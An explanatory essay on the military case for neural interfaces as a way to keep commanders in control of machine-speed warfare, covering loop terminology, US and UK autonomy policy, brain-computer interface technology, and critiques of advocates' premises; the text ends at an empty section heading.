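# Military arguments for neural interfaces to keep humans in control of machine-speed warfare

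## Human control, machine speed and neural interfaces: the basic ideas

A neural interface, or brain-computer interface (BCI), is a device that reads signals from the nervous system to control a machine, writes signals into it, or both. Doctors use such devices to give deaf people some hearing and, in trials, to let paralysed people move a cursor. Some defence agencies and officers expect AI, drones and cyber weapons to push parts of war to machine speed, a pace set by computers that is too fast for a person to follow and approve each step. They argue that neural interfaces could keep commanders in charge. This is a military version of the merger argument, the claim that humans must join themselves to AI to stay in control of it or relevant beside it.

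### In, on and out of the loop

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. Its range is about a mile. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers that distance in roughly five seconds, and in that time the gun must track the missile, open fire, compare the path of its shells with the target's and correct its aim. No sailor could do this by hand, so the crew's main decision is made earlier, when they choose whether to put the gun into automatic mode.

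Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, lists the Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence missile among weapons with autonomous features that have served under a human operator for decades. Faster missiles make human control harder. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), gives the example of hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and would cross a mile in about a second. Against them, a ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react.

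Writers on weapons describe the human role in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A person *in the loop* must approve each use of force. A person *on the loop* can watch the weapon and stop it, but it will fire if that person does nothing. When people are *out of the loop*, they have no part once the system is running. A Phalanx gun that waits for an operator's command to fire has a human in the loop. In automatic mode, with a sailor at the console, the same gun has a human on the loop, although the sailor has less chance to stop it in a shorter engagement.

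Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, is an early example of a weapon with nobody in the loop after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) compares it with the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that is harder to classify. The Altius can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described operators making the final decision on every target, which puts them in the loop. The labels describe how a force chooses to use a weapon as much as what the weapon can do.

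### The decision cycle

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Soldiers call it the OODA loop. On the warship, observing means picking up a fast object on radar. Orienting means working out what the object is (a missile, a friendly jet, a stray airliner) from its speed, height and course and what the crew know about the day's events. Someone then decides whether to fire, and acting means firing the gun. The shot changes the situation, and the cycle begins again.

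Armed forces want to finish this cycle before the enemy does so that they can act while their information is still accurate. The slower side responds to a situation that has already changed, and it falls further behind with each round until its decisions have little effect on events. Boyd described the faster side as getting inside the opponent's loop. He considered orienting the most important step, because acting quickly does not help a force that has misunderstood the situation.

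Computers shorten some of these steps more than others. Sensors observe continuously, weapons act within moments of a command, and software now helps with orienting by sorting radar tracks and proposing targets. The human decision can then become the slowest step, and a rival who removes it gains time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that American officials have publicly said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

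### Meaningful human control

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee human control. If an operator sees a red symbol, has four seconds to respond and approves an attack because the screen recommends it, the operator has formally authorised the attack, but the computer has made the choice. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers at the controls, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification.

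Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase *meaningful human control* for the standard that a person must do more than press a button when force is used. The person must know what the weapon will attack and in what surroundings, have enough time and information to form a view, and be able to change the outcome. No treaty defines the details, and Just Security finds the phrase as ambiguous as the official wordings that compete with it.

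Whether a weapon meets the standard also does not depend only on its loop label. An officer who spends a day deciding where, for how long and against which targets a weapon may operate might control its effects better than a colleague who approves forty targets in an hour. Governments and their critics disagree about how much of that control people must exercise at the moment of firing.

### What American and British policy require

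The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The version in force at the start of 2026 was the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop",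 supervised weapons as having a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons as having a human "out of the loop".

The rule is less strict than many people think. It does not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. As the Congressional Research Service explains, "human judgment" means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, so that the right level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the setting.

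Some of the directive's obligations are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts supervised weapons from this approval if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fire only at objects, not people. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that description. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, although claims about machine speed are perhaps easiest to believe in that field.

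Even the human-in-the-loop category has unclear boundaries. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A human selected the formation, but it is uncertain whether that selection still covers a lone tank under the trees a mile away.

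The directive was under revision in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, because AI capabilities change so quickly. The deadline was in early September, and the January 2023 text was still in force in late July. The order alarmed some Democrats in Congress, who feared that it would weaken human control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official's reply that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not guarantee this, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human input. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory duty, according to the Arms Control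 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft does not specify what such judgement would look like.

The UK Ministry of Defence uses a different phrase, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon in real time or set limits in advance, which the ministry calls "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry considers constant supervision an unnecessary constraint in some cases, for example when a ship is under hypersonic attack. In a written answer to parliament in April 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard again ruled out autonomous capabilities without such involvement.

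The United States and the UK use different terms for autonomous weapons. The UK Government told the United Nations in 2024 that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons, by which it means weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A gun that chooses and fires at its own targets within limits set by an officer is therefore autonomous under the US definition but not fully autonomous under the British one. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the government's acknowledgement that a line must be drawn, but complained that the policy gives too little detail about where. The aviation site MiGFlug reported that, under the British investment plan of June 2026, some weapons would strike without human approval of each target. That would be consistent with the 2022 wording, which never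 required such approval.

Neither policy requires a commander to keep pace with a weapon shot by shot, so the case for neural interfaces has to rest on a stricter idea of control than either government has written down.

### Kinds of neural interface

Nerve cells signal with electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An interface that reads the brain must detect those pulses or some trace of them, and most of what it can do depends on where the sensor is placed.

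Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, costs little and follows changes within milliseconds. But the skull conducts electricity poorly, while the fluid beneath it and the skin above it conduct well, so current from one patch of brain spreads sideways before it reaches an electrode. Each electrode therefore picks up a mixture of signals from several square centimetres of brain, and only activity that many thousands of cells produce in step is strong enough to register. The signal at the scalp is typically a few tens of millionths of a volt, and a blink or a clenched jaw can swamp it.

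Electric currents also create magnetic fields, which pass through bone almost undistorted, so sensors that measure them can locate brain activity more precisely than EEG can. But the fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so the equipment normally needs a magnetically shielded room and is hard to use in a cockpit. Optical devices shine near-infrared light through the scalp and use the returning light to work out how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Active parts of the brain draw more blood, but the change takes several seconds to build up, which is longer than the Phalanx has to hit its target.

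Electrodes inside the skull avoid the blurring. A thin sheet of them on the brain's surface can distinguish patches a few millimetres apart, and fine electrodes in the tissue itself can record single cells. Implanting them requires surgery, which risks bleeding and infection, and scar tissue may weaken the signal over the years. A paralysed patient may accept these drawbacks, but a healthy soldier has much less to gain. This is why DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3) in 2018 to develop interfaces that able-bodied troops could use without surgery.

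Neural interfaces can read a person's intentions and send them to a machine, or write information in by stimulating nerve cells directly. Cochlear implants write sound this way, through electrodes in the inner ear. A magnetic coil outside the head can activate a coin-sized patch of brain, enough to make a thumb twitch or make the person see a flash of light. Researchers are also experimenting with ultrasound and weak electric currents. A twitch or a flash conveys far less information than a radar picture, and a commander who hoped to follow a machine-speed battle through a neural interface would need good writing as well as good reading.

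### Measures of performance

*Latency* is the delay between an event and the response to it. For an interface that reads the brain, the delay includes the time to collect enough signal, the time to interpret it and the time for the machine to move.

*Information rate* is how much choice a person or device can convey per second, measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N options takes log₂N bits. Mistakes lower the figure. A formula in common use among BCI researchers gives the bits in each selection as

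B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

where P is the probability that the interface picks the option the user meant. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. With four options and no errors, each selection conveys 2 bits. At 90 per cent accuracy it conveys about 1.4 bits, and at 25 per cent, which is guesswork, it conveys nothing. If each selection takes two seconds, the 90 per cent interface runs at about 0.7 bits per second. A low latency does not imply a high information rate: a brain signal that means only "stop" might reach the machine very early and still convey no more than one bit.

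A detection system can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a detection when nothing is there, and a *miss* is a failure to detect something that is there. Requiring more evidence before the system responds reduces false alarms but increases misses. Averaging several recordings can reduce both, since averaging four halves the random noise, but each extra recording adds latency.

When targets are rare, false alarms are a bigger nuisance than missed targets. Suppose that 10 images in 1,000 show a missile launcher, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other images. It will find 9 launchers, miss 1 and raise about 50 false alarms, so about five in six alarms will be wrong. An analyst who has time to check the images again loses a few minutes to these errors, but there is no time for a second look before a ship's gun fires.

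## The argument that commanders need neural interfaces to keep up

DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (May 2019) announced the six research teams chosen for its N3 programme and gave a much-repeated version of the military argument. Al Emondi, the programme's manager, said that drones, AI and cyber operations may make conflicts unfold on timelines "too short for humans to effectively manage with current technology alone". He said an interface that needed no surgery could let mission commanders "remain meaningfully involved in dynamic operations that unfold at rapid speed".

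Emondi cautiously said that the fast conflicts "may" happen, and he limited his claim that people would fail to manage them to the technology of the day. "Meaningfully involved" echoes the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but is weaker, since a commander can be involved in an operation without being able to change how it ends.

The uses DARPA had in mind included directing drone swarms and running active cyber defences. Suppose a hostile program is spreading through a military network, and the defending software can stop it by cutting off whole sections, one of which handles medical evacuations. The software could act in milliseconds, but a commander who wants a say in which sections are cut off has to understand the choice and respond before the damage is done.

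### Five premises

Emondi's statement is two sentences long. To get from it to the conclusion that commanders need neural interfaces takes five premises:

- *Speed*: some combat will run faster than unaided people can manage.
- *Authority*: people must nevertheless keep authority over the force used.
- *Bottleneck*: what holds people back is mainly the channel between brain and machine, not thinking itself.
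- *Judgement*: what the interface reads from the brain is still the person's own judgement.
- *Necessity*: no other arrangement would keep human authority as well.

The conclusion that commanders need neural interfaces fails if any of its premises is false. If a commander needs ten seconds to understand an attack and half a second to press a key, the key press is not the bottleneck, and even a perfect interface would save at most a twentieth of the total time. If the device acts on an impulse that the commander would have suppressed a moment later, the fast order does not reflect the commander's judgement. And if an officer can keep just as much control by setting limits before the battle, the interface is unnecessary.

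Emondi states the speed premise and treats the authority premise as a goal, without explaining why commanders should stay involved. He says nothing about the other three premises. Other advocates have addressed some of what he leaves out.

### The case at its strongest

The authority premise predates N3. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Studies Weapons That Can Read Users' Mind* (2017) describes a conference at which Pentagon scientists presented brain interfaces as a way to improve human control over AI. They were responding to a dilemma that General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the "Terminator Conundrum". Ash Carter, as defence secretary, had said that the United States would "never" let an AI decide for itself whether to kill a person, but Frank Kendall, his head of weapons buying, feared that robots waiting for human permission would lose to enemy robots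 that did not have to wait.

If both men were right, a force might have to choose between keeping its principle and winning the battle. A neural interface seemed to offer a way to avoid that choice, because it would speed up the human's orders instead of slowing down the machines. James Christensen, a manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the conference that "we will continue to have humans on the loop". But he expected the decision cycle to become so fast that weapons would have to respond to an operator's intent as well as hand movements.

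This position is more defensible than it may first appear, because the interface only has to carry an order to stop or change target early enough to make a difference. A human on the loop does not have to match the machine shot for shot. In a short engagement, a few tenths of a second could decide whether the order arrives before the weapon fires.

*Operating at the Speed of Thought*, a 2019 press release from Johns Hopkins APL, which led one of the N3 teams, states the bottleneck premise most plainly. It says that network defenders, pilots commanding groups of drones and submarine officers reading sonar and other sensors are often "limited by conventional interfaces: their fingers, eyes and ears". The laboratory acknowledged that touch screens, mixed reality and voice control had opened new possibilities, but said that taking full advantage of fast, sophisticated systems "will require direct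 interface with the brain".

The argument is stronger if the interface also delivers information, as the eyes and ears do. A device that only replaced a button would save a fraction of a second on each order, but one that also delivered information might help a commander understand the battle sooner. DARPA wanted N3 devices to work in both directions. In *Mind Control of Machines Isn't Brain Surgery Any More*, an interview for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, Emondi described a requirement to read from and write to the brain within 50 milliseconds. That limit applied to the equipment and did not include the time the commander would spend thinking between the reading and the writing.

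Emondi also described to AFCEA how such command might work. An operator would convey "I want you to go over there", and the drone would work out the movements, so the operator would no longer have to tell it to climb five degrees and turn right. A decision aid might detect that its user was overloaded and show less data, or deliver some alerts by touch. Emondi expected the first users to sit in command centres and drone control cabins, away from the mud and salt water of the battlefield.

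This picture is attractive because people choose the purposes and leave the details to machines. It is less clear how much this arrangement depends on a neural interface. In the drone example, most of the time saved comes from the drone's ability to fly itself, and an operator could give the same instruction by speaking or tapping a map.

### The 2017 proposal to tame AI

A 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, lays out the whole argument. It opens with the question of how the Pentagon can adopt machine intelligence while limiting the risks that lethal autonomous weapons pose to humanity. Its author suggests that brain-computer interfaces may be the way to "tame the technological beast".

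The author works through Boyd's decision cycle and concludes that people observe, orient and decide well but are "output constrained", meaning slow to turn a decision into action. The article puts the delay between deciding to respond and moving at at least one second. That is several times longer than people take to press a button in ordinary reaction tests, though a pilot working through a series of controls will need more time than someone pressing a single button.

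An interface would change each step for this pilot. An infrared camera on the aircraft would feel like a third eye. AI would combine the sensor data, work out the likely results of each possible action and help the pilot choose the best one. The pilot would still decide, because "humans should not give responsibility for decisions to AI". The interface would then detect the decision in the brain and start the manoeuvre before the signal to move reached the pilot's fingers.

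That last step relies on the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that builds up before a voluntary movement. The author writes that interfaces can already translate it, and cites a prosthetic arm that a paralysed patient controlled and felt through using electrodes on the brain. The arm showed that a person can deliberately move a machine with brain signals, but not that a device can detect a decision before the body acts on it or tell a decision from a passing inclination.

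The division of labour also favours the human less than the author implies, because in this cockpit AI does much of the orienting, the step Boyd valued most. A pilot who picks the top item on a list ranked by software may have little more control than the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

Part of the article's argument rested on the state of computing in 2017. According to the article, the brain was still faster and more capable than any computer, and AI could not read and interpret a children's storybook. If people think better than computers and are slowed only by their hands, it makes sense to give them a faster way to issue commands. Language models now interpret stories routinely. As software gets better at thinking too, the pilot's deliberation accounts for more of the delay, and an interface that only bypasses the hands removes a smaller share of it.

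The article discusses human control only briefly. It cites Elon Musk's hope that people who merge with machines can avoid becoming slaves to them, then turns to cost savings. Troops might back up their memories and download skills such as flying an F-35, so they would need less training. If this cut the Pentagon's spending on personnel, operations and maintenance by 10 per cent, it would save roughly $30 billion a year. The article gives no evidence for the 10 per cent figure. It also acknowledges that a link able to write to the brain could expose troops to interception, false signals and "brain control", and calls for an oversight authority to manage those risks.

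### The Air Force's weakest component

An earlier version of the argument emphasized savings even more. In May 2010 Werner Dahm, the US Air Force's chief scientist, completed a study of the technologies the service should pursue over the next two decades. *Report on Technology Horizons* predicts that by 2030 people will be "the weakest component" in many systems and processes. It says they will be unable to keep up with the data volumes and decision speeds of their machines, so coupling people and machines more closely and augmenting human performance will become "possible and essential".

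The measures Dahm had in mind ranged from more intuitive controls to genetic modification. They included drugs or implants to improve memory, alertness, cognition, sight or hearing, and selecting recruits for particular jobs by their brainwave patterns. He conceded that some methods "may appear inherently distasteful" but warned that potential adversaries might be entirely willing to use them. At a symposium that August, he predicted that by 2030 it would be difficult to tell where the human ended and the machine began, as Mayer (2010) reported for the Air Force in *Chief Scientist describes future technology*.

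The main reasons for this were cost and tempo. Dahm said manpower was the largest running cost the Air Force needed to cut, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, quoted him on the manpower savings "which we desperately need". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force's 'Technology Horizons' makes science fiction a reality* gives the example of an air operations centre, where several hundred people put together the daily orders that assign aircraft to missions. Adaptable software could take over many of the steps. Dahm said such systems would give the United States a "tremendous operational edge" over adversaries "limited to human decision and control".

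So in this argument, human control is a handicap for the enemy. Dahm worried about whether commanders could trust autonomous systems, but proposed better testing as the remedy. Adaptive software can encounter a nearly infinite number of situations, and engineers had no method of checking its behaviour across them. Dahm wanted the Air Force to develop one, and did not propose linking a person to the system to provide that assurance.

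A notice at the front of the report says that its conclusions are the chief scientist's own and not necessarily the official position of the Air Force or the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011) predicted a substantial increase in the service's science budget and cited the report's findings as one reason for it.

### Performance and authority

Dahm and Emondi both thought that people would fall behind their machines, and both wanted a closer connection between the two. But they relied on different premises, as did the other advocates:

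| Source | Speed | Authority | Bottleneck | Judgement | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahm, U.S. Air Force, 2010 | States | Leaves out | Partly contradicts | Leaves out | States, for performance |
| *Proceedings* author, U.S. Naval Institute, 2017 | States | States | States | States | Assumes |
| Officials in Breaking Defense, 2017 | State | State | State | Assume | Assume |
| Emondi, DARPA, 2019 | States as a possibility | States as a goal | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes |
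| Johns Hopkins APL, 2019 | Assumes | Leaves out | States | Assumes | States, for performance |

Dahm makes a performance argument, recommending that people be augmented because they will otherwise hold back the system and because rivals may do it first. This partly contradicts the bottleneck premise, since drugs or implants for memory and cognition would have little point if thinking were not also a limit. In 2019, Emondi made an authority argument that commanders should stay involved in the fighting even though machines could act faster without them.

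The performance argument and the authority argument can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. For example, a ship's gun in automatic mode might fire half a second after detecting a missile. It might take one second if an operator approves the shot through a neural interface, and 1.3 seconds if the operator presses a button. On the performance argument, the ship should use automatic mode unless the operator catches enough mistakes to make up for the delay. A strict version of the authority argument rules out automatic mode. That argument favours the interface over the button only if the operator understands the situation as well after one second as after 1.3.

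The arguments therefore need different evidence. An experiment in which an interface shortens reaction times directly supports the performance argument. To support the authority argument, the experimenters would also have to show that people thought through their faster responses, and that they refused bad recommendations at least as often as they did without the interface.

If two rivals both adopt faster interfaces, neither gains an advantage, but the fighting speeds up and their commanders have no more time to think than before. Someone who cares only about performance may accept this to avoid losing, but someone who wants interfaces to keep humans in control has a reason to limit the pace itself, perhaps by agreement with the other side.

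DARPA has used both arguments for the same programme. Its first announcement of N3, *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018), described pairing humans with computers to keep pace with the "speed and complexity" of future missions, but did not mention keeping commanders involved. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon wants to bring mind-controlled tech to troops* (2018), a news summary of the call for proposals, likewise described combining computers' processing power with people's ability to react and adapt. The authority argument came with Emondi's statement fourteen months after the first announcement. That October, in MIT Technology Review's *The US military is trying to read minds* (2019), Emondi said the devices "are really for" directing drones and swarms "at the speed of thought".

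Speed and control are compatible aims, but the technical targets that Emondi described to AFCEA were for speed and precision. They were the 50-millisecond limit and a resolution of one cubic millimetre for devices that stayed entirely outside the body. A team could have met both targets without learning whether its headset gave a commander more control over an operation.

Advocates offer the least support for the premise that commanders need neural interfaces. Breaking Defense considers two alternatives, holding the machines back or letting them act freely. It omits a third, having officers set limits beforehand, which the Pentagon's directive already allowed.

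### The rationale in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, other writers were reporting the argument. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that some analysts see humans as "the most inefficient element" in a force of intelligent machines. It presents neural interfaces as one possible response, "allowing soldiers to remain cognitively engaged" as decisions speed up. The wording combines Dahm's diagnosis with Emondi's aim.

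Mantellassi and Madziwa also describe how neural interfaces could make the problem worse. If information passes more easily between people and AI, decisions may accelerate further, leaving less time for human thought and giving the algorithm more influence. It could also become hard to tell the machine's input from the person's judgement. These objections challenge the judgement premise, and they apply most strongly to the two-way interface, which would do most to relieve the bottleneck.

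John Patrissi, a counterterrorism analyst studying at the US National Intelligence University, restated the authority argument directly in *Neurowarfare’s Threat to Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, published by HSToday in 2026. He writes that neural interfaces "may become essential to ensure that humans remain actively involved in decision-making", and credits the idea to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. But his subject is the danger of putting such devices into nuclear command. An attacker who could inject false signals or jam the link might corrupt the authority it was meant to preserve.

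Israel's defence ministry has been the most open about current work. Alona Barnea, head of its neurotechnology division, told a conference in February 2026 that technology is advancing at an extraordinary pace while people's abilities remain largely the same. According to Calcalist's *We are working on using the brain to communicate with drones*, Barnea's researchers are studying how one person might manage a swarm. In an interview, Ynetnews' *Flying drones with your eyes*, Barnea summed up the principle as "AI executes. Humans decide" and said that human judgement matters "more, not less" on an autonomous battlefield.

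That is the clearest statement of the authority premise, but Barnea does not claim that a brain link keeps humans in charge. She argues for one because a commander should not have to let go of a weapon to direct a drone. Eye movements or hand motions would work just as well, and Calcalist's account of the interface work mentions eye and muscle signals. She compares human control to a driver usually following a navigation app but ignoring it when it is wrong, which requires no neural interface. Another of her projects, an AI "digital twin" that would give the advice a particular commander might give, could even lead people to consult the real commander less often.

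In an opinion article for The Jerusalem Post, a fellow of the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, goes further than the ministry and calls the human operator "the bottleneck" against a swarm of 500 attack drones. The fellow predicts that interfaces will cut reaction times from seconds to milliseconds by bypassing the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Barnea described a slower, simpler method to Ynetnews, in which people learn to produce motor-cortex signals for commands such as left, right and forward.

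A less ambitious US project became public in January 2026. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that the Air Force and the company Neurable are spending $1.2 million to find out whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. Christensen's 2017 plan included this kind of monitoring, so that aircraft could detect whether their pilots were alert. It may help a commander decide who should rest, but it does not transmit orders to a weapon.

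Some American defence writers share the worry about speed but do not call for neural interfaces. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI asks a person to approve a particular strike, it is far too late for that person to exercise control, and they want human choices to guide the system earlier. An article on cognitive warfare from INSS, the strategic studies institute of the US National Defense University, recommends handing the functions that depend on speed to AI under human direction and keeping judgement and responsibility with people. Both proposals accept the speed and authority premises but reject the necessity premise, because they would preserve human authority by changing when people decide and what they decide about.

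## Defence studies that forecast neurally augmented soldiers

Between 2013 and 2021, officers, government scientists and policy analysts wrote longer studies of what neural interfaces might do for armed forces, and several put dates on their predictions. Most wanted the technology because it would give their side an advantage over rivals. Only one study, from the RAND Corporation, gives keeping people in control of fast weapons as a prominent reason, and its researchers were unsure that an interface could do this.

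### Two officers' forecasts for 2032 and 2040

The earliest predicted dates come from student papers at Air University, where the US Air Force educates its officers. Moore (2013), in *The Brain Computer Interface Future*, thought it likely that neural interfaces would "dominate military systems in 2032". Moore, a lieutenant colonel and physician assistant, imagined an operator exchanging data directly with a remotely piloted vehicle, without the delays of sensing and moving. The exponential growth of computing power encouraged this forecast, as did a tenfold rise between 2000 and 2010 in published research on one type of EEG signal. That rise shows growing scientific interest, but it is weak evidence of how much information the signal can carry. Moore called communication between brain and computer the "fundamental impediment" and expected research to overcome it in the coming decades.

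In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Cutter (2015) set the forecast in 2040 and called it conservative. Cutter, an Air Force major with a background in laboratory medicine, argued that people and computers achieve more together than either does alone. Average chess players with ordinary laptops had beaten both unassisted experts and powerful computers. Sonar analysts working with software had misidentified fewer undersea objects than the software did alone, and players of the online game Foldit had worked out protein structures that computers had failed to solve.

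Cutter describes no brain interface in any of these examples, so they are better evidence for teamwork with computers than for a new way of connecting to them. Two of them are also out of date. A human partner now adds little to a top chess program, and since 2020 the AI system AlphaFold has predicted protein structures without human players.

Cutter ruled out brain surgery as "wholly inappropriate for human application", so the brain would have to be read from outside. Cutter thought a portable version of the hospital MRI scanner could do this within 25 years, and pointed to hand-held magnetic resonance devices that scientists had used on Antarctic ice cores. But MRI brain scanners, like optical devices, track slow changes in the blood, and a smaller scanner would be no faster. Cutter acknowledged the delay and suggested pairing the scanner with a faster method.

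Both officers gave military advantage as the reason to proceed. Moore thought the technology could have an effect on American dominance comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and wanted the United States to lead the field and stop others from acquiring it. Cutter thought no military would have a monopoly on the technology and that trying to prevent its spread would be impractical. If Cutter is right, Moore's comparison is weak, because the advantage of nuclear weapons depended partly on how few countries had them.

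### An expert panel's forecast for 2050

A Pentagon study group spent a year on the subject, starting in September 2018, and published its results in *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), whose lead author was a scientist from an Army laboratory. The group ranked nine human abilities by their effect on the battlefield, putting situational awareness first and the sense of smell last. It then wrote case studies of four technologies it considered feasible by 2050: artificial eyes, enhanced hearing, a network of implants that controls the muscles, and two-way data transfer with the brain. Panels of specialists reviewed the literature, and 50 experts discussed the results at a workshop, where they voted on statements about the future and commented anonymously.

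The group thought the first three technologies would improve performance gradually and the brain link would be revolutionary. It predicted that specialists such as special forces, pilots, drone crews and intelligence staff would be using neural implants by 2030. It expected wider use by 2050, with troops controlling weapons, receiving data from drones and communicating from brain to brain.

The method was better suited to exploring consequences than to predicting when the technology would arrive. Emanuel and colleagues say that they did not focus on how scientists and engineers would develop it. Their report does not give probabilities for its predictions or explain how an experimental implant would become standard equipment for healthy pilots within about a decade. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knew whether doctors could reverse the procedure for implanting electrodes, and that this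 might limit how many troops accepted them.

The group again gave advantage as the main reason for enhancement, writing that the military would adopt it for the "sole purpose of adding a competitive edge" that helps troops survive. It discussed human authority over weapons in one paragraph, where it wrote that Pentagon rules of engagement require a human in the loop for lethal actions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contained no such general requirement. The group also asked a good question, whether it is enough for one person who controls several weapons through an implant to interpret the intelligence and decide alone, but left the answer to future policy.

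Its muscle-control case study shows that a closer connection can also reduce a person's control. Optical threads under the skin would stimulate muscles with programmed pulses of light, so a computer could move a novice's limbs to perform a skilled task. The computer would be directing the soldier even in normal use, and the group worried that an enemy might take over the system.

The National Defense University's *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier* presents a similar vision, in which soldiers progress from body sensors and automatic doses of medicine to "full cyborg integration". The automatic doses could later include drugs to improve troops' thinking and physical performance.

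### RAND's game and the question of authority

Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tried to find out what soldiers would do with the technology if they had it. In July 2018 they brought together specialists in neuroscience and military technology with serving and former officers for a one-day game. The players received an imaginary toolbox, which covered:

- sharing data and decisions with a computer
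- controlling machines directly
- communicating from brain to brain
- monitoring troops' mental and physical state
- enhancing thinking
- enhancing physical performance
- training

In the first scenario troops cleared a building, and in the second they responded to an ambush and evacuated a casualty. Both sides used technology projected for about 2040. Players used poker chips to show which tools they wanted for each of six military functions, such as command, intelligence and protection. They had three chips for each tool and could use none. Two RAND analysts then played the enemy and looked for ways to exploit the players' choices.

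Players most often chose shared decision-making, direct control of machines and physical enhancement. They rarely chose training or cognitive enhancement, perhaps because the missions were so short. The researchers had picked urban infantry combat as a hard test, since infantry soldiers tend to distrust new technology and cities reduce its advantages. They concluded that interfaces would probably be useful even there.

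This is modest evidence, and Binnendijk and colleagues warned against overstating the results of a single game. Players gave up almost nothing to use a chip, and the rules assumed that the tools existed. Players said the devices' value would depend on how reliable they were in combat, and some doubted that a brain link would be better than a radio for telling the rest of the unit where they were. Many of the experienced operators also insisted that a human with a rifle should still do the shooting inside the building, because the task needed judgement and accountability.

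The RAND researchers discuss human authority at more length than the other studies. They start from a hypothesis by Chinese and American scholars that AI could make operations too fast for human decision-making. In that case, they write, an interface may be "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged", and successful integration would become the central strategic advantage in war. On this view, the side that kept its people in control would also fight better.

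That is a conditional version of the necessity premise, and the passage does not compare interfaces to limits that officers set in advance. In the same report, Binnendijk and colleagues also question the judgement premise, writing that even if an interface made people fast enough, it is "not clear" that the decisions would allow reasonable moral judgement. They also worry about responsibility, because investigators can often trace an unlawful strike back through a series of separate decisions, but this would be harder if several people and machines had been exchanging thoughts almost instantly.

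Some of the risks that came up around the game directly affect command. An enemy might jam the brain's weak signals, and a commander who relied on them could lose control at a critical moment. A shielded helmet might help, but it would add weight and restrict the wearer's view. Senior officers with direct access to soldiers' minds might also overrule the squad leaders who know those soldiers and the situation best, which would keep a human in charge but move control further from the fighting.

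The researchers also found a "trust deficit", especially among infantry. Some soldiers might not want the government to see inside their minds, while others might become unable to fight without the devices. The researchers recommended starting with medical uses, non-surgical devices and personnel who already work closely with machines. They also recommended thorough testing before any use in combat.

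### The human as a platform

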